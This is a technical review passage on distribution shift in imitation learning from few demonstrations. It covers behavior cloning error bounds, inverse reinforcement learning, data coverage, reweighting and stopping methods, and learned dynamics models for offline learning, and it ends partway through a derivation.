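# Distribution shift in imitation learning from few demonstrations, and conservative model-based remedies

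## Imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and data coverage

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns a skill from recordings of an expert, who may be a person or another program. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define its aim as approximating the expert's policy (the rule for choosing actions) from data on the expert's behavior. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

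Imitation learning runs into trouble when there are few recordings, because they contain only the states the expert passed through. A good driver rarely drifts toward the ditch, so a learner that does drift has no example to follow. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches on its own is called distribution shift, or covariate shift. Practice would help, but it can be dangerous on a real road or a real patient. Several research groups have therefore built a model of the environment from existing data, let the learner practise inside it, and added caution where the model is likely to be wrong.

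### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function scores every state-action pair, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

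*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent stands on hard ground (state A) or on sand (state B), and at each step it either moves or stays. Moving succeeds with probability 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B. Staying in A succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent slips into B. Staying in B always succeeds and earns a reward of 1, because there is food on the sand. Everything else earns 0.

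A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to move in A and stay in B. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts on the sand and eats forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it starts on hard ground, the expected return is about 8.8, since the crossing takes time. The horizon is the number of steps before the process stops. It is infinite for this agent, so γ has to be below 1 to keep the sum finite. A walking task that stops after 1,000 steps has a horizon of 1,000.

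The occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s) · π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. For the best policy in the example, starting from A, the occupancy measure is about 0.12 for moving in A, 0.88 for staying in B, and zero for the other two state-action pairs. Averaging the reward with these weights and dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.88 / 0.1 = 8.8, the same return as before. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward function, which makes the measure useful for imitation when the reward function is unknown.

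### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behavior cloning (BC), the direct approach, fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. If the policy outputs probabilities, the loss is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which falls as the policy gives more probability to the expert's actions. BC needs no reward function or transition probabilities, but its loss measures errors only in the expert's states. *Physical AI* points out that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts for itself, because small errors can compound.

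Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the expert's behavior is optimal or nearly so, then computes a policy for that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe BC as learning how the expert solves the task and IRL as learning why. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which does not help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference the robot can apply on streets absent from the demonstrations.

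A second advantage, according to the textbook, is that a reward can transfer to a robot with a different body, for which the expert's exact actions would be wrong. Both advantages depend on inferring a suitable reward, which the demonstrations alone do not determine.

### Why many rewards explain the same behavior

Suppose an observer watches the agent cross to the sand and eat. A reward of 1 for staying in B explains this behavior, and so does a reward of 5. Adding a penalty of 100 for staying in A, which the agent never chooses to do, does not change the fit. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) treated this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. More data of the same kind will not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about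 optimal behavior. For problems that include an entropy term, their method of identifying the reward needs demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless because certain changes to the reward never alter the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give two in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rescaling and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel in pairs and leave a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

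Other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never show. With a small dataset, those states make up most of the state space. A reward function fitted to ten minutes of good driving can give almost any value to driving on the verge, and a policy that maximizes this reward may end up there. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this problem reward extrapolation error in *CLARE*.

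An imitator does not need to know the true reward if it matches the expert closely enough. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the kerb. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the learner's expected discounted features lie within ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1. However, several policies and rewards can satisfy such a condition, so an algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

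### Maximum-entropy IRL

When several policies match the expert's feature averages, maximum-entropy IRL selects the one with the highest causal entropy, which measures how random the actions are given what the agent knows when it acts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes this choice as the least biased explanation of the data. Gleave and Toyer explain that, in environments with chance outcomes, maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories instead would also favor randomness in the environment, pushing the agent toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

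In the form that Yue and colleagues use, the problem reads:

min over r { max over π [ α · H(π) + average r on the learner's pairs ] − average r on the expert's pairs + ψ(r) }

Both averages are over occupancy measures. H(π) is the causal entropy, the weight α sets how much randomness counts, and ψ is a regularizer that constrains the reward. (Some papers reverse the signs and write a maximum over rewards and a minimum over policies. The problem is the same.)

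For a fixed reward r, the inner maximization is reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. For a fixed policy, the outer minimization raises the reward on state-action pairs the expert visits more often than the learner, and lowers it on pairs the learner visits more often.

The sand example shows one round of this. The reward starts at zero everywhere, so only the entropy bonus matters and the learner picks both actions with equal probability. Its occupancy measure is then about 0.24 on each action in A and 0.26 on each action in B. Subtracting these from the expert's figures gives the direction of the first reward update, leaving ψ aside: +0.62 for staying in B, −0.26 for moving in B, −0.24 for staying in A and −0.12 for moving in A. Although the expert moves when in A, the reward for doing so falls because the random learner spends more time in A than the expert does. But it falls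 less than the reward for staying in A, and moving leads to the sand, where the reward for staying has risen. The next policy will therefore move from A to the sand more often.

For a fixed reward and α = 1, the best policy has a closed form, the softmax:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions a′. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smoothed version of the maximum over actions. If there are only two actions and their Q-values differ by 1, the policy takes the better one 73% of the time. If they differ by 5, this rises to 99.3%. No action has zero probability, so an expert's mistake is treated as unlikely rather than impossible, which suits human demonstrators. Gleave and Toyer also prove that, when the reward is linear in its features, this procedure follows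 the same gradient as maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under the softmax policy.

In a small MDP with known transition probabilities, the algorithm can compute the inner step directly by updating Q and V until they converge and deriving the policy from them. It then adjusts the reward slightly and repeats. For a robot, the transition probabilities are unknown, so after every reward change the algorithm must run the policy in the real environment, both to improve it by trial and error and to see which state-action pairs it visits. For example, a hypothetical run with 200 reward updates and ten 1,000-step rollouts per update would need two million real steps. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, regard this need for online trial and error as a serious limit on the method's practical use.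 Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that trains a classifier to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's, also relies on online rollouts.

The rollouts also correct the reward. If the reward is too high in an unvisited region, the policy goes there and the next update lowers the reward. Offline methods have no real rollouts, so they must rely on a learned dynamics model for this correction. They add penalties because the policy can exploit the model's errors.

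### Global and partial coverage

How far a dynamics model can stand in for the real environment depends on what its training data contain. Researchers measure this with a ratio. Let D(s, a) be the share of the dataset that a state-action pair makes up, and ρᴱ(s, a) the expert's occupancy measure. The coverage coefficient is the largest value of ρᴱ(s, a) / D(s, a) over all pairs. Suppose a clumsy agent has recorded 1,000 transitions in the sand example:

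| State-action pair | Expert occupancy | Share of dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.88 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Move in B | 0 | 0 | no demand |

The coefficient is 4, which means that the expert's occupancy of any state-action pair is at most four times the dataset's. Because this number is finite, the dataset has partial coverage, meaning that it contains everything the expert does. It lacks global coverage, which requires a finite ratio for every possible policy. A policy that sometimes moves in B has positive occupancy on that pair, while the dataset has zero, so the ratio is infinite. If the recordings of staying in B were missing instead, the dataset would lack partial coverage too, and it would contain no examples of what follows the expert's most common action.

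Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, build their method on the partial coverage condition. (They average over a finite horizon instead of discounting, but the idea is the same.) The condition applies to the large, diverse dataset collected by weaker policies, not to the few expert demonstrations. That dataset need not contain a complete good trajectory, as long as the expert's state-action pairs appear somewhere in it. Global coverage is much harder to get. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, observe that collecting such data requires an exploratory policy, which is itself very hard to find in large environments.

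Even a finite ratio can be too large to give a useful guarantee, and Uehara and Sun warn that this can happen in continuous state spaces. Chang and colleagues therefore also use a relative condition number, which compares the two distributions by their features instead of pair by pair. Roughly, it indicates whether the data vary enough in every feature direction that the expert's behavior uses.

Total variation distance measures the overall difference between two distributions P and Q:

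TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. In the table, the distance between expert and dataset is half of 0.02 + 0.68 + 0.66, or 0.68. The same formula measures a dynamics model's error. If moving out of A succeeds with probability 0.8 and the model predicts 0.7, the distance for that pair is 0.1. Some papers leave out the ½, so their errors can be as large as 2. The distance is convenient for proofs because, with rewards between −1 and 1, the average rewards under two distributions differ by at most twice their total variation distance.

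The two measures can give very different results. If the expert spends 1% of its time on a pair that the dataset lacks, and the rest matches closely, the total variation distance is about 0.01 while the coverage coefficient is infinite. Whether the missing pair matters depends on the task. For a walking robot, it might occur at the moment when the robot catches its balance.

### The usual test bed: MuJoCo and D4RL

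Most experiments in this area use the physics simulator MuJoCo. The standard tasks involve controlling a hopping leg (Hopper), a pair of legs (Walker2d) or a two-dimensional running animal (HalfCheetah). *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

The offline data usually come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark with several datasets for each body. The "random" dataset records an untrained policy. For "medium", the team trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped training early, and recorded a million steps of the resulting policy. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that this policy achieves about one-third of the expert's performance.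 "Medium-replay" contains all the experience the agent collected in training up to the medium level, so it covers a wide range of states but varies in quality. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts.

For imitation, these datasets differ mainly in coverage. Medium-expert data include the expert's state-action pairs almost by construction, whereas random data almost never contain a fast, stable stride because the random policy soon falls over. Researchers can run the trained policy in the simulator and score it accurately, which is hard to do with logged data from a real system. Fu and colleagues included the walking tasks in their benchmark for consistency with earlier work, but argued that recordings of partly trained agents do not reflect the mixed data people collect in practice.

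## Behavior cloning from few demonstrations: how errors compound

### A car that leaves its lane

Suppose the expert always drives straight down the middle of a lane. Behavior cloning (BC) on a few such drives gives a policy that copies the driver closely, but at each step in the lane it steers out with probability 0.01. The recordings contain no driving outside the lane, so we assume that the car never returns.

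After t steps, the car is off the lane with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps off the lane. Over 200 steps the average is about 114, or about three times as many. If the car could return in one step, each error would put it off the lane for only one step, and the average over 100 steps would be about 1.

| Length of drive | Steps off the road, no return | Steps off the road, return in one step |
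|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

If the car cannot return to the lane, doubling the length of a short drive nearly quadruples the cost. On long drives, the car almost certainly leaves the lane early, and the cost approaches the length of the drive. BC's training loss is the same in both columns because it covers only states in the lane.

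### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the performance gap between a cloned policy and its expert can grow with the square of the horizon. To see why, suppose the expert is deterministic, the horizon is H steps and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step t, in states from the expert's runs, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps.

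Until its first error, the learner follows a path that the expert could have taken. The probability that it has erred by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is never more than Hε. At worst, an error forfeits all reward from then on, so the expected loss at any one step is at most Hε. Summing over H steps gives

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H · Hε = H²ε

where J is the expected total reward. The loss cannot exceed H either, so the full bound is the smaller of H and H²ε.

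For the ten-step drive with ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, about twice the actual expected cost of 0.53. The actual cost is lower because the car's errors are spread evenly over the drive, and late errors add little to the total. A policy that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards has the same average error, but its expected cost is exactly 0.1 × 10 = 1. If a policy can always recover within u steps, each error adds at most u to the cost, so the total is at most uHε, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

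The bound takes ε as given and does not specify how many demonstrations are needed to achieve it. Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth uses a hypothetical learner that errs at a fixed rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that BC makes no errors in this example after seeing a single expert trajectory.

### How many demonstrations BC needs

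Rajaraman and colleagues derived how ε depends on the number of demonstrations N for problems with a finite number of states |S|. Their learner copies the expert wherever it has seen the expert act, so it can err only in states missing from the data. A state that the expert visits with probability p is absent from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. It therefore adds at most p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected error.

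This product peaks at about 0.37/N, when p is close to 1/N. Common states are almost always in the data, and extremely rare ones hardly matter. Most of the trouble comes from states that the expert visits about once in the whole dataset. With |S| states, the expected error is at most about 0.37|S|/N, and the quadratic bound becomes, up to a constant,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ |S|H²/N

With 50 states and 100 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of a possible 100 takes about 18,500 demonstrations.

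No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove it with an environment in which the expert's action always leads to a state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. Most states are drawn with probability 1/(N + 1), so each has roughly a 37% chance of being absent from the demonstrations. In an absent state the learner can only guess, and after a wrong guess it earns no reward for the rest of the episode. The resulting loss is again of order |S|H²/N.

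The limit holds even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and query the expert for the right action in each state, as in the interactive method DAgger. Once the learner reaches the dead end, the expert can't teach it anything useful. On a real road, a driver who drifts can usually steer back, and the expert can demonstrate how.

Knowing the transition probabilities lowers the limit. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, whose loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. With a horizon H of 100 steps, the factor that depends on H falls from 10,000 to 1,000. MIMIC-MD splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it uses the transition probabilities to choose actions that make its state visits match those in the second half, so it can, in effect, plan a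 way back to states the expert visits.

MIMIC-MD is mainly of theoretical interest because its optimization problem has no efficient general solution. But its analysis also covers approximate transition probabilities, with some extra error, so a learned dynamics model could supply them. Chang and colleagues train such a model on diverse data so that the policy can learn to recover from mistakes. Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the worst-case loss is still of order |S|H/N, because the dynamics don't determine which action the expert would take in a state that no demonstration contains.

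### When the horizon drops out of the bound

Foster and colleagues (2024) showed that behavior cloning can sometimes avoid any dependence on the horizon if it minimizes the logarithmic loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) and *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) discuss this result and its conditions.

The logarithmic loss −log π(a | s), summed over a demonstration, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy reproduces all the expert's actions in that demonstration. BC with this loss therefore evaluates a policy on whole trajectories.

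For a deterministic expert, a short counting argument explains why the horizon disappears. Let Π be a finite set of deterministic candidate policies that includes the expert's. Suppose one candidate departs from the expert somewhere along the way in a fraction p of runs. It agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). The probability that any candidate this bad survives is then at most |Π|e^(−pN). With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving policy satisfies

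p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / N

The horizon does not appear in this formula. A run loses reward only if it contains a departure, and then it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. The expected loss is therefore at most R · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of runs, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. With 20 demonstrations the bound is 84%, which is too weak to be useful, so removing the dependence on run length does not make a small dataset sufficient.

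The bound can still depend on the horizon H through R and the size of Π. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with H. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the destination, R stays at 1. The size of Π does not grow with H when one policy, such as a single neural network, chooses the action at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues instead allow a separate rule for each step, so with |A| actions, log|Π| is H|S| log|A|. Setting R = H then gives H²|S| log|A|/N, which matches the earlier quadratic rate apart from the factor log|A|.

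Foster and colleagues' result is compatible with the quadratic bound. The bound holds ε fixed as the horizon grows, but when the same policy is used at every step, longer demonstrations also supply more training examples, so ε falls. In the road example, a learner trained on 200-step drives might err with probability 0.005 per step instead of 0.01. It would then spend about 74 of 200 steps off the road, the same share as 37 of 100.

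If the expert acts randomly, the guarantee gains a second term, which falls only as 1/√N. The size of this term depends on how much the random choices affect the expert's expected return.

The assumption that Π contains the expert is harder to satisfy in practice. A human driver may respond to a sound that the policy's camera does not record, and then no policy in Π can match the human exactly, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses such cases with interactive methods, in which the learner acts and finds out which of its unavoidable errors seriously hurt its performance. When expert data are limited, the method also uses additional offline data.

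### Continuous actions

All these guarantees count an action as either right or wrong. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple class of functions for which n samples are enough to learn the expert's action to within about 1/n, yet the probability of an exact match is zero. The error rate ε is then 1, and the quadratic bound guarantees only that the loss is at most H. Foster and colleagues' guarantee fails for the same reason. Counting nearly correct actions as correct does not solve the problem, because small differences can grow exponentially with the horizon.

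Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for systems that seem easy to control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is exponentially stable both under the expert's control and under any fixed sequence of actions. Exponential stability means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The learner has only the expert's trajectories and does not know the dynamics.

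Let εₙ be the action error that a good learner can reach with n demonstrations, measured in the expert's states. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which any learner restricted to simple policies has, on at least one problem, an expected cost of order

1.05ᴴ · εₙ

or more, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can change between nearby states. A simple policy here is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds the same random noise everywhere, if it adds any. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If the action error falls as 1/n, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps requires about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep this bound at the same level.

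A one-dimensional example, much simpler than their construction, illustrates the danger. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of the lane and u the steering command. There are two possible cars, and the second has its steering reversed:

Car 1: next x = 0.5x + 0.6u  
Car 2: next x = 0.5x − 0.6u

The expert steers u = −x in the first car and u = x in the second. In both cases, each step takes the car to the other side of the middle, at a tenth of its previous distance. But if every demonstration starts exactly in the middle, x and u are always zero, and the recordings from the two cars are identical. A learner that adopts the wrong rule multiplies its distance by 1.1 at each step, so an initial error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

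Never steering would be safe in this example, because the distance would then halve at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this option with a construction in which the expert's demonstrations also require other actions, and no simple policy can reproduce the demonstrations while keeping both candidate systems stable.

The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations. It applies to BC, and also to IRL and offline reinforcement learning if they have only expert trajectories and return a simple policy. Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations therefore does not avoid the problem, but a learner that knows the dynamics can avoid it by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

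Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system from their proof and found that a standard network trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less. Random commands and zero commands gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and by the end both had smaller errors than every learned policy.

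If the system itself is unstable, like a pole balanced on a hand, any algorithm that learns only from the expert's usual trajectories will have exponentially growing error in the worst case. But if those trajectories are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable, plain BC's errors compound only to a limited extent. In the steering example, a few drives that start slightly to the left or right would reveal which car it is.

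### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Two common practices in robotics reduce how much errors compound, without a dynamics model or repeated queries to the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyze when each one works.

The first is action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, outputs a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before observing again. The policy can't react to new states during the sequence, but in a stable system this gives its errors time to fade. If a flawed policy reacted at every step, it could keep amplifying them.

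In the steering example, suppose the car is the second one, but the learner has adopted the rule for the first. If the learner checks the car's position at every step, the car's distance from the middle after four steps is 1.46 times its initial distance. If the learner instead plans all four commands at once, it predicts that the distance will shrink to a tenth of its previous value at each step, so the planned commands shrink just as fast. The actual distances after the four steps are 1.1, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.12 times the initial distance. The first command is still wrong, but the car's own stability then removes most of the resulting error.

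Chunking requires the system to be stable without feedback from the policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet this condition when the policy outputs target positions, because a fast low-level controller steers the arm toward each target. Chunking would not help with the balanced pole, which falls between the policy's observations.

For systems less tolerant of errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert corrects it. Random noise of a fixed size is enough. It doesn't have to move the system in every direction of the state space, because it produces visible deviations in the directions in which errors would grow.

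They tested noise injection on two MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large noise improved performance substantially and matched more elaborate methods that collect expert data over several rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, noise improved performance reliably, while the multi-round methods sometimes did worse. These results are encouraging for simulated robots, but the method requires access to the expert during data collection, so it cannot be applied to existing recordings. It also requires that the expert can be disturbed safely, which makes it a poor fit for tasks such as surgery.

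Noise injection also exposes a weakness in the usual measure of coverage. A dataset of the expert's own behavior has a coverage coefficient of 1, the best possible value, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training on it can still lead to errors that grow exponentially. In continuous control, a dataset also needs examples from near the expert's path.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

A dataset may also record the expert's actions correctly but misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. For example, a camera might fail more often in summer, or engineers might record some rooms of a building more often than others. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this kind of bias with DrilDICE, which they first presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

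DrilDICE trains the policy against an unfavorable reweighting of the data:

min over π { max over d [ average of C(s) under d − α · D(d, data) ] }

Here C(s) is the difference between the policy's action and the expert's in state s, and d is a distribution over state-action pairs. The divergence D measures how far d moves from the data, and α sets how strongly the objective penalizes that shift. The inner maximization gives more weight to states where the policy errs, and the outer minimization trains the policy on the reweighted examples.

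Without further limits, the inner step could put nearly all the weight on one bad state, even if no policy would spend much time there. DrilDICE therefore requires d to satisfy the Bellman flow constraint. The weight on each state must equal its share of starting states plus the discounted flow into it. This restricts the reweighting to occupancy measures, which are distributions that some policy could produce.

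Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in Four Rooms, a small grid world, with datasets in which one room or one action made up 40% of the examples. Room 3 originally accounted for 8.9%. With its share raised to 40%, BC scored 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. The difference was larger in the worst quarter of episodes, where BC scored 55.3 and DrilDICE 80.2.

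They then altered the proportions of states or actions in the D4RL expert data for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. DrilDICE had the highest average score of six methods in 17 of 18 settings. In one Walker2d setting it scored 77.6, compared with 30.4 for BC and 46.0 for a robust method without the flow constraint.

Another experiment drew the training examples mostly from the early or late part of each expert episode:

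| Task | Part recorded most | BC | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Early | 61.5 | 84.3 |
| Walker2d | Late | 8.1 | 48.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Early | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Late | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Reweighting helps most when the data contain the necessary states in the wrong proportions. The late HalfCheetah data probably contain too few examples of starting to run, and a policy that cannot start never reaches the fast strides it has learned. Reweighting cannot supply missing states, so DrilDICE does not directly solve the problem of the car outside its lane, where there are no examples to reweight.

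Seo and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between a policy's action error and its return when they trained on short segments of demonstrations, which supports the earlier warning about imitation loss.

### Stopping when the demonstrations give no clear answer

If the data do not determine what to do, the policy can stop or hand control to a person. Goel and colleagues developed SeqRejectron to do this when the environment changes after training, for example when a car trained on dry roads drives on ice. The learner has expert demonstrations from the original environment, and recordings of the expert in the new one that show the states but not the actions.

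SeqRejectron starts with a set of policies that all fit the demonstrations. One of them, the base policy, controls the agent, and the algorithm selects a few others as validators. The agent continues as long as every validator would take the same action as the base policy, and stops at the first disagreement. The policies agree in familiar states because they fit the same data. They may disagree in an unfamiliar state, which indicates that the demonstrations do not determine the correct action there.

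The algorithm uses the recordings from the new environment to help choose validators that disagree early enough. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that a small number of validators is enough, regardless of the horizon or the number of candidate policies. With n trajectories from each environment, the stopping rate in the original environment and the loss before stopping in the new one (as a share of the largest possible cost) are both of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors.

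A single disagreement is little evidence of a real difference between policies that choose actions at random, so SeqRejectron instead measures the squared Hellinger distance between two action distributions p and q, 1 − Σ √(p(a)q(a)). This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The algorithm adds up these distances along the trajectory and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a set limit.

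Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five environments, with 30 expert demonstrations from the original environment in each case. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. They measured how much of the gap between the base policy and the expert this closed in the new environment, and how often the policy stopped unnecessarily in the original one:

| Environment | Change after training | Gap closed | Stops in original environment |
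|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures are averages over eight runs of 100 episodes and include everything the expert does after taking over. They measure whether the policy hands over in time, not whether it has learned to cope with the change. The method also does not limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, and after a large change the policy may stop in nearly every episode. That may be acceptable with a safety driver in the car, but not for a robot working alone.

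Selecting validators carefully mattered less than the theory might suggest. It beat random selection in Pendulum, where SeqRejectron closed 99.8% of the gap and random selection closed 73%, with both allowed to stop in at most 5% of the original episodes. In the other four environments, random selection and a simple vote among the policies did about as well. The distance measure made a large difference in Space Invaders, where it closed 68% of the gap at the same 5% limit, compared with 4% for counting disagreements between the policies' most likely actions.

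Stopping also depends on the agent reaching unfamiliar-looking states while there is still time to act. SeqRejectron closed only 11–14% of the gap when BipedalWalker's torque was cut to 60% instead of 40%, or when there was wind. It closed none of the gap after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the states that followed resembled those in the demonstrations.

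## Learned dynamics models and penalties for their errors

Recordings of worse drivers may show what happens when a car outside its lane steers back. A dynamics model, or world model, uses such data to learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. (As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models*, many researchers now use "world model" more broadly, for general-purpose simulators that include video generators.)

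The main techniques come from offline reinforcement learning (RL), where the dataset records a reward for every transition and the aim is to maximize reward rather than imitate a demonstrator. Imitation methods later adopted learned dynamics models and the safeguards against their errors.

### What a model adds

A recording shows the result of one action in each state it passes through, while a model can predict the results of other actions. The model can also combine parts of different recordings. If one driver drifts toward a ditch and another steers back from the same position, a rollout in the model can contain both the drift and the recovery.

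In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether this lets a policy go beyond its data. They took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MBPO, an earlier algorithm that trains a policy in a learned model without a penalty, scored 2,971, and their penalized method, MOPO, scored 4,017. The best method without a dynamics model scored 1,070. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle from data on running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded episode, while MBPO scored 14.

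### Model exploitation

A policy exploits a model when it scores well in that model by using the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven because the model lets it pass through a wall.

A learned model's errors do more harm than one would expect from their number, because training a policy in the model favors policies whose returns it overestimates. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn 10 in reality, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2.

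Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, observed the effect by testing policies in the real simulator while training them in an unpenalized model. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, performance first improved and then fell quickly after a few hundred updates. An offline agent can't correct its model by visiting the overestimated states.

### The simulation bound

To bound the difference between a policy's modeled and real returns, let J be its expected return in the real environment and Ĵ its expected return in the model. The rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1. Let Wₖ be the expected return when the policy runs for its first k steps in the model and the rest in the real environment. Then W₀ = J, and Wₖ approaches Ĵ as k grows.

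Wₖ and Wₖ₊₁ differ in only one transition, which comes from the real environment in the first case and from the model in the second. Their difference is therefore γᵏ⁺¹ times the expected value of

g(s, a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) in reality

where V is the policy's real value function and (s, a) is the pair at that step. Adding up the differences for all k gives

Ĵ − J = γ/(1 − γ) · average of g(s, a)

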